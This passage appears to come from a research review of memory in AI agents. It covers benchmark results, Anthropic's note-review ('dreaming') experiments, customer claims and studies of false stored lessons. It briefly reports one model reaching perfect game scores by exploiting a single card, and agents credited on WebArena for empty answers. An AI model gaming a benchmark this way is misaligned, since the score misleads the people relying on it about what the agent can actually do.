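The deep-research tasks come from BrowseComp-Plus. In these tasks, an agent can reuse either facts or search methods. Suppose one question asks when Vanuatu became independent, describing the country only through clues, and a later question uses the same clues to ask who led the country at the time. An agent that saved the country's name does not need to identify it again, but its searching may be no better than before. If the saved name was wrong, the second answer will be wrong too. An agent that saved a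 good way of working through clues could use it for any country. Both kinds of reuse help on a compositional sequence, but mainly reusing methods helps on held-out questions, which is why the limited gains on held-out tasks matter.

The highest accuracy listed for Shu and colleagues' research tasks is 90 percent on the first pass through the sequence and 89 percent on the second. For coding tasks, the figures are 66.7 and 64.6 percent. The highest scores did not rise on the second pass, even though the tasks were the same. However, these are the best scores from several memory designs, so different designs may have scored highest on each pass, and a score of 90 percent leaves little room to improve. Measuring how much memory contributed would also require the scores of an agent without memory on the same tasks.

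*AgentStream* (2026) includes such a baseline for BrowseComp-Plus. It tests memory methods on six benchmarks, run separately, one after another, and with all their tasks mixed together. The table gives the results for ACE, which keeps an evolving playbook, with GPT-5.4 as the agent's model.

| Arrangement | BrowseComp-Plus | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 50.0 | 45.8 |
| Each benchmark separately | 48.0 | 46.9 |
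| One after another | 50.0 | 48.8 |
| Mixed | 42.0 | 41.7 |

ACE never improved the search score on BrowseComp-Plus. It lowered the score by 8 points when tasks were mixed, but this is weak evidence by itself. All the scores on this benchmark are multiples of 2, which suggests a set of 50 questions, so 8 points would be four questions. The average over six benchmarks also fell when tasks were mixed, so a playbook with advice about coding, customer service and search may be worse than a playbook about one of them.

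*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tests a remedy on code repair. The system files each lesson under a family of tasks and recalls it only for that family. Over 27 sequences in random order, this raised average performance by 6.3 points over one shared memory and by 5.5 points over an agent that never updated its memory. The shared memory was therefore 0.8 points worse than no updates. In a separate comparison using the same stored lessons, changing only the rule for recalling them raised performance from 71.3 to 81.6 percent, so the lessons were sound and the harm came from applying them to the wrong family.

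### When there is nothing useful to recall

A sequence of unrelated questions is the extreme case of a naive sequence. Son, Han and colleagues (2026) measured the overhead and benefits of memory under these conditions in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*. In their system, several agents split a question into parts, find evidence, reason about it and check the answer. The system can also store the agents' reasoning and recall it for later questions that look similar. The researchers tested the system with and without this memory on eight sets of about 100 questions, including HotpotQA and versions of 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

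Memory raised accuracy by 1.5 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.1 to +4.6, so the effect could be zero. It also increased the model's peak working memory for a single call by 0.368 mebibytes, or about 2 percent. This increase is small but, unlike the gain in accuracy, statistically clear.

Recall could seldom help because each question came with its own evidence. Son and colleagues also had to empty the store before each condition, because otherwise agents in a rerun would retrieve their earlier answers to the same questions. In one earlier run, all 100 questions already had a stored record. Once the store was emptied, the system could recall something for only 24 percent of the questions in the six sets the researchers checked.

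Even that figure was too high, because the system recalled a record when its question was similar enough to the current one, and the questions in a set shared the same instructions. When the researchers removed this template text, the share of multi-hop questions with anything to recall fell from 10 to 1 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 16 to 7 percent on MuSiQue. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the questions did overlap beyond the template because they shared subject vocabulary. The system could recall something for 86 percent of them, but accuracy on those questions was 1.2 points lower with memory than without.

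Son and colleagues also describe errors in their own earlier tests. In one, the system wrote records but never read them, so the agents that were supposed to have memory ran without it. In another, memory appeared to add 37 points on MMLU-Pro, but the researchers had fixed the code that reads the chosen option letter in only one condition. With the same code in both, the difference was 1 point. On another test set, a server outage during the run without memory produced an apparent gain of 7.1 points, which disappeared when the researchers excluded the failed questions. They recommend counting how often recall happens, checking the store for test questions before a run, changing only one setting between conditions, and repeating the runs.

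They conclude that a memory effect on unrelated questions is more likely to be an error than a finding. That suspicion is reasonable for memories that store reasoning on particular questions, but it is too broad as a rule for all stored guidance. FINDER's advice on how to write queries and when to stop can help with two questions that have no facts in common, and its large effect on one model is hard to dismiss as an error. The evidence against memory here also comes from a single system. On the 138 questions where recall was possible, the confidence interval runs from −7.3 to +4.6 points, so the effect could be useful or harmful.

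### Returning puzzles in Continual-ARC

At the other extreme, Continual-ARC guarantees that past work will be useful. It uses puzzles from ARC, a series of tests in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. Each of the 25 puzzles in the sequence appears eight times, with a new grid each time, so the same rule applies but earlier answers don't. A puzzle typically appears about three times in a short period, then does not return for about 30 turns.

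The agent can submit an answer or ask for a worked example of the rule. After submitting, it learns only whether the answer is right. Each wrong answer and each example adds one penalty point, up to eight of each, and a failed puzzle gets the full 16. Every puzzle starts a new conversation, so the agent can carry over only what it has saved. It knows from its instructions that the puzzles will return.

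Lenton and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna in prime-agent, hermes-agent and OpenClaw, three harnesses with built-in memory. None saved a measurable amount on returning puzzles. With two other models, the researchers used only prime-agent and compared it with simpler programs. After the sequence, they froze each memory and tested it on 100 new grids from the same 25 puzzles. The table shows the share of the wiped copy's spending that each version saved.

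| Version | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| prime-agent as shipped | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| Told to save anything useful | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Told to keep a program for each puzzle | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| No harness, old examples shown again | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| No harness, programs saved automatically | 0.65 | 0.81 |

With its normal instructions, prime-agent did worse than a program that showed the model every example it had already paid for. The agents mostly failed to save the right information or to retrieve it. GLM-5.3 Flash wrote down a rule for every puzzle, but prime-agent showed it only six stored entries at a time and chose them before the next puzzle was known. As a result, the model received the right rule only 40 of the 154 times a puzzle returned. With GPT-6 Luna, prime-agent kept a note for later sessions only if the model marked it as global, which the model never did. Hermes-agent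 loaded its notes every time, but they contained general advice that did not affect spending. OpenClaw never moved anything into its long-term memory.

A fixed train-and-test split can hide these failures. ExpG, for instance, attached each note to the tool it described, so the agent was certain to see it. The good results from such tests show what an agent can do with guidance it sees, but an agent that manages its own memory may never see that guidance.

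More specific instructions greatly increased the savings. The researchers told the agent to write a Python program for each puzzle, check it against the examples, save it under that puzzle and run it when the puzzle returned. With GPT-6 Luna, the three harnesses then saved between 0.62 and 0.72. The wiped copy had the same instructions, so this saving came from what the agent kept. When the instruction was only to save anything that might help, prime-agent saved 0.42, and the other two harnesses' savings were too small to distinguish from zero. The harnesses could therefore store and reuse what mattered once a person had specified it. Qwen3.5-9B needed more help, and saved 0.34 only when GLM-5.3 Flash wrote its notes and both models had the instructions.

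The results come from one fixed sequence of puzzles, and some of prime-agent's built-in skills failed to load during the tests. Results might be better with a different sequence or a repaired harness.

#### Why returns with notes are a poor comparison

The right rule reached GLM-5.3 Flash on some returns and not on others, but comparing the two groups can be badly misleading. Agents tend to write more about puzzles that give them trouble, so the notes may appear mostly on hard puzzles. Suppose a hard puzzle takes 8 units of effort without a note and 6 with one, while an easy puzzle takes 2 without a note and 1 with one. Returns with a note would then take about 6 units and returns without one about 2, so the notes would look harmful even though they helped every time.

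The same problem arises whenever a system decides for itself when to show a note. A worse result on those returns may reflect the puzzle's difficulty or a long gap since it last appeared. To measure the effect of the notes, researchers would have to show or withhold them at random on the same returns. Comparing against the wiped copy solves the problem for the memory as a whole, because that copy faces exactly the same grids, but it can't isolate the effect of one kind of note.

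#### No improvement on new puzzles

None of the harnesses saved a measurable amount on 100 puzzles that the agent had never seen, even with the detailed instructions. All the rules in the sequence are built from one library of 160 basic operations, so an agent could in principle have stored these operations and reused them. But the agents stored nothing more general than programs that each solve one puzzle.

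Training did help. When Lenton and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash during the sequence, it saved 0.57 on familiar puzzles and 0.29 on new ones. It solved 47 to 52 of the 100 new puzzles, compared with 18 before training. Part of this gain came from learning to use the harness, since the untrained model solved 31 of the new puzzles without the harness. The comparison also favours training somewhat, because the training relied on a stronger model that worked from expert instructions. But when the same stronger model passed on its knowledge as notes and programs, working from the same kind of instructions, the smaller model did no better on new puzzles.

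### Practice at a board game

Each ARC puzzle takes a few steps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built EBR-bench to test whether agents improve at a long and unfamiliar task. The benchmark uses Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes up to 21 objectives. One playthrough takes a person two to four hours. The agent plays repeatedly and can write notes, and only its last playthroughs count towards its score.

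The first results, from Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), showed no improvement by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 over 30 playthroughs. The models tried few of the possible card decks, although the choice of deck can double the achievable score. They also kept taking avoidable "fatigue", which uses up the player's cards. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round to it, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play.

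To test whether poor notes were the problem, the researchers gave the agents a strategy guide based on an experienced player's advice. The agents completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives but still far fewer than the expert's 20. So better notes would have helped, but the agents also had trouble applying good advice. A later, more explicit guide had a larger effect.

Newer models do learn from practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page, as it stood in December 2026, describes a better test, which compares an agent given ten playthroughs with one given two. Each is scored on the better of its last two playthroughs. When an outside auditor reviewed the benchmark in July, the extra practice made no measurable difference or lowered the score. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one of the settings tested, and other leading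 models completed two or three more. These gains are modest for eight extra attempts at a game with 21 objectives.

GPT-6 Astra made a much larger jump. Epoch AI reported in October that it reached a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one powerful card. The best human player in Epoch AI's tests had used the same card. The researchers have since banned the card because they want to measure skill at the whole game, and a single trick can bypass much of it. Finding the trick is a success for someone who only wants the task done, but it could raise a score sharply without showing that the agent can learn much else.

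The comparison between ten playthroughs and two measures the benefit of more practice, but it can't separate the effect of the agent's notes from that of the automatic summaries. Models run out of context several times in one playthrough, so even the agent with two playthroughs needs notes and summaries, and the comparison is not a true wiped-memory test. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, when the harness summarised its history earlier. That is as much as most of the newer models gained from practice. The auditor, Generality Labs, also found that agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI chose not to make the agents tidy their notes because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure.

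### How puzzles and games differ from search

Messy notes may do less damage in a game than in research. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) examines the files an agent wrote while playing 25 small games without instructions. Each game has several levels, and a strategy that works on one level can fail on the next. The agent added to its notes but never removed old claims, even when they conflicted. It also abandoned 74 percent of the scripts it had written before a change of level. With Claude Opus 5, it still cleared between 179 and 183 of the 183 levels.

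The harness kept a complete log of every action and its result, so when two notes disagreed, the agent could check them against the log. A search agent can keep a log too, but that log contains only what the sources stated. If a page gave the wrong date, the log will contain the same wrong date.

The worst mistakes in Wu and colleagues' games came from reusing values from one level on the next, where they were wrong. The agent eventually fixed this by rewriting its scripts so that it had to supply the value each time. Search workflows with blanks for the film or the country use the same idea. The blanks protect the agent from reusing an old value, but they don't check whether the new one is correct.

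Puzzles also make it unusually easy to decide what to save. In Continual-ARC, the agent can test a program on the worked examples before storing it, the verdict on each answer is always right, and a puzzle's rule never changes. A search agent rarely learns for certain whether its answer was correct, and it can test a piece of advice only by running more searches. The savings of 0.62 to 0.72 on returning puzzles are therefore probably higher than a search agent would get on returning questions.

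However, the lack of improvement on new puzzles may understate how much stored guidance can help search agents. Every new ARC puzzle has its own rule, while a search agent uses the same search engine for every question. Advice about that engine can therefore help with questions the agent has never seen, and FINDER's gains came on such questions.

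## Reports from developers and deployed products

Companies that sell agents publish their own results on memory. These usually involve newer models and more realistic work than academic tests do, but the companies choose the tasks, the baselines and which results to publish. The most informative report is Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), which tested the memory of its Claude models on a database, a video game and large collections of documents. *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes the experiments in detail.

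### Notes during a task and dreaming afterwards

An agent that takes notes while it works has to decide what to keep before it knows what it will need. If it writes down a misunderstanding, a later session may trust it. Anthropic's remedy is a scheduled process called dreaming, which *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced as a research preview in May. Between sessions, a model reads the stored notes and the records of past sessions, looks for recurring mistakes and useful workflows, and rewrites the notes. Developers can let it change the memory automatically or approve each change first.

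Dreaming is a form of distilling that covers many runs at once and can revise old lessons as well as add new ones. Unlike compaction, it can combine the sessions of several agents (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Some notes are useful in every session, so the harness can load them at the start without waiting for the agent to look for them. This avoids the problem in Continual-ARC, where good notes often never reached the model, but it also puts any mistake in those notes into every session. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, which works as an index to the rest, according to 机器之心. Its documentation warns that the agent follows long instruction files less closely.

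### Memory by model generation

Anthropic's clearest test of memory uses a task from Continual Learning Bench, a public benchmark. The agent answers a series of questions by querying a database. After each answer, it receives the correct one and can write a note. Every question starts a new session, so the agent carries over only what it saved in its memory folder. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's report, lists these average scores.

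| Model | Without memory | With memory | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 |

All three models improved a lot. The two newer ones improved less than Opus 5 because they started with higher scores and finished at about the same level.

机器之心 reports that older models wrote worse notes. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses. Opus 4.7 collected its notes in one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Sonnet 5 marked answers as confirmed and wrote corrections after mistakes. Opus 5 was the first to complete the cycle of recording a mistake, guessing its cause, testing the guess and writing a rule for later questions. Most of its entries included the reason for believing the rule.

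The task is easier to learn from than most real work because a deployed agent seldom receives the correct answer after every attempt. Opus 5's notes also contained answers to earlier questions, so some of its improvement may come from facts stored about that database, which would not help with a different one.

#### Instructions that help and instructions that hurt

The researchers also varied what they told the models about memory. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 improved clearly when told only that they had a memory folder, but lost most of that improvement when told to record only failures. This is probably because the rule stops the agent from saving a method that has just worked, so its notes list approaches to avoid but none to use. Wang, Jin and colleagues' image agent also did best with material from both correct and incorrect runs.

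Sonnet 4.6 needed more direction. It read its notes before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten without a reminder. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.6 to read the notes first and to test its guesses explicitly, its score nearly doubled. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) gives the scores for an older model as 0.364 and 0.641. The higher score is about what Sonnet 5.5 achieved without memory. The two scores compare two sets of instructions, so they don't show the net effect of memory.

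### 413 files and one badge

Anthropic had models play Pokémon Red, a long role-playing game in which players earn badges as they progress. It gave each model a folder for notes and compared two of them after about 10,000 steps. Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge. Fable 5 had won four. 机器之心 counts nine Fable 5 files in two folders and one at the top level, which probably explains Lorica's total of 10.

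Sonnet 3.7 wrote a file for every battle, every item and every character it met. These records went out of date as the game changed, and managing them took up more and more of the model's time. Around step 10,000, it began its fourth main memory folder. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine and did not move in the game.

Fable 5 did not store in its memory anything it could see on the screen, such as its money or position. Its top-level file held current goals, plans for the next important battles and its own rules for using the memory. It kept routes in one folder and lessons about how the game works in the other.

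A small store of notes can still contain doubtful lessons. After seven failed attempts to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, Fable 5 changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded. It then wrote a rule to change the timing after three or more failures. But catching a Pokémon is partly luck, and the eighth attempt might have worked without the new timing.

The comparison doesn't show that short notes caused the better result, because Fable 5 is a far stronger model and would probably have played better than Sonnet 3.7 with any notes or none. A proper test would run one model with each folder. The 17 steps without a move do show that note-taking can take time away from the task. 机器之心 adds that Opus 5.5, which also kept a small set of notes, finished the game.

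### Correcting a false note

One of the Pokémon experiments changes a note while keeping the model and the game the same. To reach Cerulean City, the player has to go through Mt. Moon, a cave system entered from the west and exited in the east. Near the entrance is a one-way drop back to the earlier road. Claude used the nearby Pokémon Center as a landmark but wrote down that it was on the eastern side. When Claude left the building, it therefore concluded that it had already passed the mountain and marked Mt. Moon as done.

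A few steps later, Claude fell down the drop. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude assumed it had walked too far west and didn't correct its false note. It fell two more times, wrote that it should stop going in circles, and continued only because the harness sent an automatic reply. It then retreated to the previous town and never reached Cerulean City.

The researchers ran dreaming on the folder containing this note. Claude compared the note with the session records, found the contradiction and corrected the location. 机器之心 reports that, with the new note, the agent walked straight back to Mt. Moon and eventually reached Cerulean City.

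This is good evidence that one false note can mislead a capable agent for a long time, and that a review can fix it. But it is a single example chosen by the company that sells the feature, and it doesn't show how often dreaming misses a false note or spoils a correct one. The session records were also a reliable check in this case because they contained what the game had shown.

### A wiki built from company documents

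Dreaming can also organise material that did not come from the agent's own work. In one experiment, Opus 5 agents built a wiki from the internal files of Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had acquired. The files numbered about 350,000 and contained about 420 million tokens. Over 128 sessions, the agents explored the files, wrote pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the originals. The researchers then asked 25 questions and scored each answer against a list of criteria.

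| Help available to the agent | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki alone, after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki alone, after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search alone | 53% |
| Search and the finished wiki | 61% |

The wiki alone did worse than search alone, but adding it to search raised the score by 8 points. These figures, also from 机器之心, are based on only 25 questions. An answer that misses one criterion is likely to miss related ones too, so the true difference could be considerably smaller or larger.

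The combination also saved about 20,000 tokens per question. Over 25 questions, that comes to about 500,000 tokens, or fewer than 4,000 for each of the 128 sessions that built the wiki. A session spent exploring files would almost certainly use more than that, so the wiki would have to be used for many more questions before it saved as many tokens as it took to build.

Four legal tasks from LAB, a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, show when such a wiki is worth having. On 24 questions about mergers, more than half of which required information from several files, answers met 87 percent of the criteria with the wiki and 73 percent with search alone. On a task where a single file usually contained the needed fact, the wiki made no clear difference. For another set of ten documents, Claude wrote a wiki of 68 pages and 203 kilobytes, though the documents totalled only 115 kilobytes.

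The fourth task concerned the contracts of a company in a simulated acquisition. Several agents wrote to one shared table and overwrote each other's entries, and a report based on the result covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Claude studied the failures, revised the instructions for building the wiki and built it again. This time a single agent wrote the page for each contract and quoted its terms word for word. According to Lorica, the new version captured all 57 facts. Since the revision drew on failures from the same task, this score doesn't show how well the new instructions would work on other contracts.

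All these wikis contain knowledge about documents, so they offer little direct evidence about lessons from earlier runs. The revised instructions are closer to stored guidance, because they record what went wrong and how to avoid it.

### The 39 percent figure

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* introduced two features alongside the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The memory tool lets the agent read and write files outside its prompt, and context editing removes old tool calls and results when the prompt is nearly full. On Anthropic's internal search evaluation, the two features together improved performance by 39 percent over the baseline, and context editing alone improved it by 29 percent.

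Context editing alone therefore produced most of the improvement. If the baseline score is 100, context editing raises it to 129 and both features together raise it to 139, so the memory tool adds about 8 percent over context editing alone. These percentages are relative, and Anthropic did not publish the baseline score. A 39 percent improvement would take an agent from 20 to 27.8 percent correct, or from 50 to 69.5 percent.

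Even the last 8 percent may have nothing to do with earlier tasks. An agent can save a finding to a file halfway through a long search and read it again after context editing has removed the original result. This is useful, but it doesn't draw on previous runs, and the evaluation didn't separate it from uses that do.

### What customers report

The largest claims come from customers of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents. Harvey's agents used dreaming to remember things such as patterns in tool use and workarounds for particular file types. Anthropic reports that the agents' completion rate rose about sixfold in Harvey's own tests, but gives no starting rate, number of tasks or description of the comparison.

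Harvey's agents must have been failing at least five tasks in six before the sixfold rise, since a completion rate can't exceed 100 percent. If many of those failures had the same cause, such as a file type the agents could not open, one note could have fixed a large share of them. Er and colleagues found that on office tasks, too, much of the gain seemed to come from avoiding a few repeated mistakes. An agent that already completes most of its tasks could not improve nearly as much.

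In Anthropic's announcement *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, Rakuten credits memory with 97 percent fewer first-pass errors, 27 percent lower costs and 34 percent lower latency. Wisedocs reports 30 percent faster document verification. The announcement doesn't define a first-pass error or describe the agents used for comparison. Netflix, another customer, has its agents save corrections that a person makes during a conversation, so some of what these systems store may come from people.

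These claims are believable as reports that memory solved a particular customer's problem. Readers can't use them to estimate what another customer should expect, because companies whose agents gained nothing are unlikely to appear in an announcement.

### Developers who found less benefit

Other developers question whether agents need distilled notes. *The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026) reports tests in which the software company Hatchery let agents query complete logs of their past activity. These agents matched or beat specialised memory systems on the major memory benchmarks, and stronger models benefited more. Dreaming added nothing for strong models that could already use the logs. Kumar argues that any summary discards details before anyone knows which will matter, whereas an agent with the full log can choose the relevant details once it has the question. Hatchery has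 its own memory system design, so this evidence also comes from a seller, and recalling facts from a log is easier than doing a new task better.

The developer theahura (2026) reports in *Agentics* that letting agents look through earlier sessions brought "zero performance benefit" on software tasks, as long as the agents had other forms of context. Automatically mining the sessions for improvements also did little unless a person took part. theahura's company had a commercial reason to find that logs help, because it had built a product around them.

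This result fits Fable 5's approach to Pokémon. A software project already contains its code and often its tests and documentation, so an old session may add little that the agent can't find in the project. But in the database task, the agent could get the correct answers to earlier questions only from its notes.

### The model's skill with notes

Anthropic's database experiment compared models using a simple memory, a folder of files, whereas most academic studies compare memory systems while keeping the model fixed. It mainly shows how much the results depend on what the model does with that folder. Sonnet 4.6 had the same opportunity as Opus 5 to write and reuse tested rules, but it often failed to read its own notes.

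When a memory system helps a weak model, it may therefore be supplying habits that a stronger model already has, such as checking a guess before saving it. Results from small models, including the four-billion-parameter model in *Memory Tax*, are a poor guide to how the same system would affect a leading model. A fixed procedure can even hurt a strong model by preventing something it would otherwise do well, as the instruction to record only failures did.

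Even a skilled model can still need detailed instructions, though. In Continual-ARC, GPT-6 Luna did best when its instructions named exactly what to keep, whereas the failures-only rule excluded much of what was useful. Detailed instructions seem to help when their author knows the task better than the model does. That can change with the next model, so Lorica recommends revisiting the memory instructions with every change of model.

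## Studies of wrong and outdated guidance

A stored lesson can mislead an agent in three ways. Suppose an agent that books meetings has noted that the calendar tool accepts dates only in the form 2026-10-15. The note may never have been true, because the call that prompted it failed for some other reason. It may have been true until the developer changed the format. Or it may still be true of the calendar tool but cause errors when the agent applies it to a hotel-booking tool that expects 15/10/2026. Most of the negative transfer that Kim and colleagues found in coding was of this last kind.

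Wrong and outdated lessons need different remedies. A stricter judge can keep out lessons that were wrong from the start, but it won't catch those that were correct when the agent wrote them and became outdated later.

### How false lessons get past a judge

Many systems learn only from runs that a judge has accepted as successful. Suppose 60 percent of an agent's runs succeed, and the judge accepts 90 percent of the successes and 30 percent of the failures. Out of 100 runs, it accepts 54 successes and 12 failures. So 12 of the 66 accepted runs, or about 18 percent, are failures that the system will treat as examples to follow.

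In general, if *p* is the share of runs that succeed, *s* the share of successes that the judge accepts and *f* the share of failures that it accepts, then the share of failures among accepted runs is

(1 − *p*)*f* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With the same judge, the share of bad examples is higher on harder tasks, where the agent most needs reliable ones. It is 33 percent when the agent succeeds 40 percent of the time, and 57 percent when it succeeds 20 percent of the time.

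The judge in this example is right about 82 percent of runs, which is better than some judges in use. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ReasoningBank's judge was right 72.7 percent of the time on WebArena's shopping tasks. Allard and colleagues' agent was about as unreliable when it judged its own runs.

Checking runs against an answer key can still let in bad examples, because a run can get the right answer by luck. Some WebArena questions have no answer on the site, so the expected reply is "N/A", but the benchmark's scorer often accepted an empty reply too. An agent that gave up halfway got the same credit as one that had checked everything. Song and colleagues had a model review 7,937 runs that the scorer had accepted. The model flagged 412 of them, about 5 percent, as successes for the wrong reasons, and in 345 of those the agent had given no answer. On the map site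 the share was 14 percent. Two people checked 200 of the accepted runs, and the model agreed with them in 183 of the 194 cases where they reached a clear, shared verdict.

#### The "N/A" lesson

An early version of Hippo, a memory system by Song and colleagues, stored a lesson that led to failures on later tasks. The original task was to find repositories with more than 100 stars to which the user had contributed, and the expected answer was "N/A". The model that wrote the lessons could see this answer, and it advised returning "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. Three later tasks were similar but did have answers. The agent recalled the lesson, returned "N/A", and failed all eight attempts at each task.

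A later version of Hippo wrote a different lesson, which was to open the user's own projects, sort them by stars and check the counts. With that lesson, the agent succeeded in all eight attempts at each of the same three tasks.

The bad lesson is literally true, since "N/A" is the right answer when nothing passes the threshold, but it gave the agent no way to find out whether anything did. Song and colleagues are cautious about the cause because they changed two things between the versions. They excluded lucky successes and hid the expected answer from the lesson writer, so the case can't show which change mattered.

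#### Comparing several attempts

The current version of Hippo has the agent attempt each task eight times. A judge checks both the reasoning and the result, and a model compares the attempts and writes one lesson that states when it applies. The system then compares the new lesson with similar old ones and may delete any that the new one replaces. The table shows success rates on WebArena with GPT-5.6 Sol, in percent.

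| How the system makes and updates lessons | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 64.2 |
| Summarise each attempt separately, only add lessons | 61.3 |
| Compare attempts, only add lessons | 70.1 |
| Compare attempts, rewrite old lessons freely | 54.6 |
| Compare attempts, add and delete lessons (Hippo) | 72.9 |

Comparing attempts made the largest difference. With free rewriting, the agent did almost 10 points worse than it did without memory. When the researchers replaced the judge with plain success and failure labels, the success rate fell by 1.8 to 8.5 points, depending on the website. It fell most on the map site, which also had the most lucky successes. But this change also removed the judge's explanations of failed attempts, so lucky successes may account for only part of the drop.

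The WebArena results probably overstate what a user would gain, because the judge saw the expected answers and many tasks come right after others from the same template. The agent had failed every attempt at a question about spending on food, and the judge's diagnoses stated that the expected total included part of the shipping cost. On a later question about home decoration, the agent without memory answered $260.69 all eight times, while the agent with the resulting lesson added $5 for shipping and gave the expected $265.69 all eight times. The agent could hardly have learned that convention without feedback based on the expected answers. On a third question, the same lesson led the agent to divide the shipping cost in a way the benchmark rejected.

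The coding evidence is cleaner because the judge had access to neither the official result nor the correct solution. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, Hippo raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 81.5 to 88.5 percent.

Song and colleagues also ran a long sequence of coding tasks. After 400 of them, the agent with Hippo solved 82 percent of 50 unseen tasks, compared with 66 percent for a version that never deleted a lesson. Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank helped at first but eventually fell below the no-memory baseline. By then ReasoningBank had 665 entries and Hippo had 83. The test can't show whether the extra entries did harm because they were false or because they crowded out better ones.

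### Removing stored claims one at a time

To find out how many stored claims do harm, Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, removed them one by one. They used three task sequences from Continual Learning Bench, the benchmark that Anthropic used for its database test. Partway through each sequence, they froze the memories of four systems and split the contents into single claims. The effect of a claim *a* is

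Δ(*a*) = average score with the whole memory − average score with everything except *a*,

measured on later tasks for which the system would have shown the claim to the agent. They repeated each comparison five times and counted a claim as harmful if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for Δ(*a*) was below zero. The table gives the percentage of harmful claims. Trace2Skill and SkillOpt both distil runs into reusable skills.

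| Task sequence | Mem0 | ACE | SkillOpt | Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 11.7 | 20.2 | 25.9 | 32.7 |
| Cohort | 13.4 | 18.9 | 26.1 | 28.8 |
| Codebase | 12.5 | 23.1 | 28.0 | 26.0 |

If no claim had any effect, only about 2.5 percent would count as harmful by chance. The true rates could be higher than the measured ones, because a memory may contain the same bad advice twice, and removing one copy would then change little.

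These percentages combine all three faults, so they do not measure how often the claims were false. In the database sequence, the structure of the database changes after the 20th task, and the researchers froze the memories after the 30th, so the memories could still contain accurate descriptions of the old structure. In the codebase sequence, the agent learned while working on one Python library, Tablib, and was tested on another, Tenacity, where a correct claim about Tablib may be useless or misleading.

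Huang and Ma's remedy is to withhold some claims from the agent until later tasks support them. If the environment has directly confirmed a claim, such as the name of the column that holds order amounts, the agent sees it from the next batch of tasks onwards. A claim that goes beyond what the agent observed, such as a rule about which orders count as revenue, stays hidden until its count reaches three. Each supporting observation from later tasks adds one to the count, and each contradiction subtracts one. The system deletes a claim whose count stays too low for three batches in a row.

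On the database sequence, this rule raised Trace2Skill's score from 0.158 to 0.224 and SkillOpt's from 0.147 to 0.192, with smaller improvements on the other two sequences. In the researchers' own system, RIKA, the database score was 0.281 with the rule, 0.265 when every claim had to wait, and 0.225 when none did. Waiting is therefore useful, but requiring it for claims that the environment has already confirmed slightly lowers the score.

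The same count is slow to filter out outdated claims. If a general rule has reached a count of ten and then stops being true, it takes eight contradictions to bring the count below three. The more support a rule has built up, the longer the agent keeps following it after it becomes outdated.

### Checking a lesson against its original run

A false lesson often conflicts with the run it came from. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, ExpeL had stored the rule that a household task to examine an object by lamplight is finished once the object is next to a lit lamp. The agent followed the rule and failed a task it could solve without memory. The original run showed that the rule was wrong, but the agent had no access to that run.

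WikiTrace gives the agent that access. After each run, a model writes a summary of why the run succeeded or failed, along with up to three lessons. Each lesson states when it applies and links to the summary and the complete run. The agent is instructed to open the original run when an action fails, or when a lesson lacks detail, comes from a failure, or conflicts with another lesson.

The researchers compared WikiTrace with a version that had the same lessons but no past runs for the agent to open. A model also classified the cause of each failure on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory but failed with memory. The average score without memory was 79.5.

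| Method | Average score | Failures examined | Wrong lesson | Lesson out of scope | Other misuse of memory | No link to memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | 80.3 | 101 | 31 | 5 | 13 | 52 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 81.6 | 68 | 2 | 11 | 19 | 36 |
| ReasoningBank | 81.7 | 78 | 15 | 8 | 14 | 41 |
| Lessons without links | 87.0 | 62 | 15 | 11 | 12 | 24 |
| WikiTrace | 90.2 | 46 | 7 | 6 | 15 | 18 |

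Agents fail some tasks by chance, and nearly half of the 355 failures had no visible connection to anything in memory (last column). Among the rest, the form of the guidance seems to matter. ExpeL's general rules were often wrong, while Agent Workflow Memory's procedures, which came only from runs judged successful, were seldom wrong but more often out of scope.

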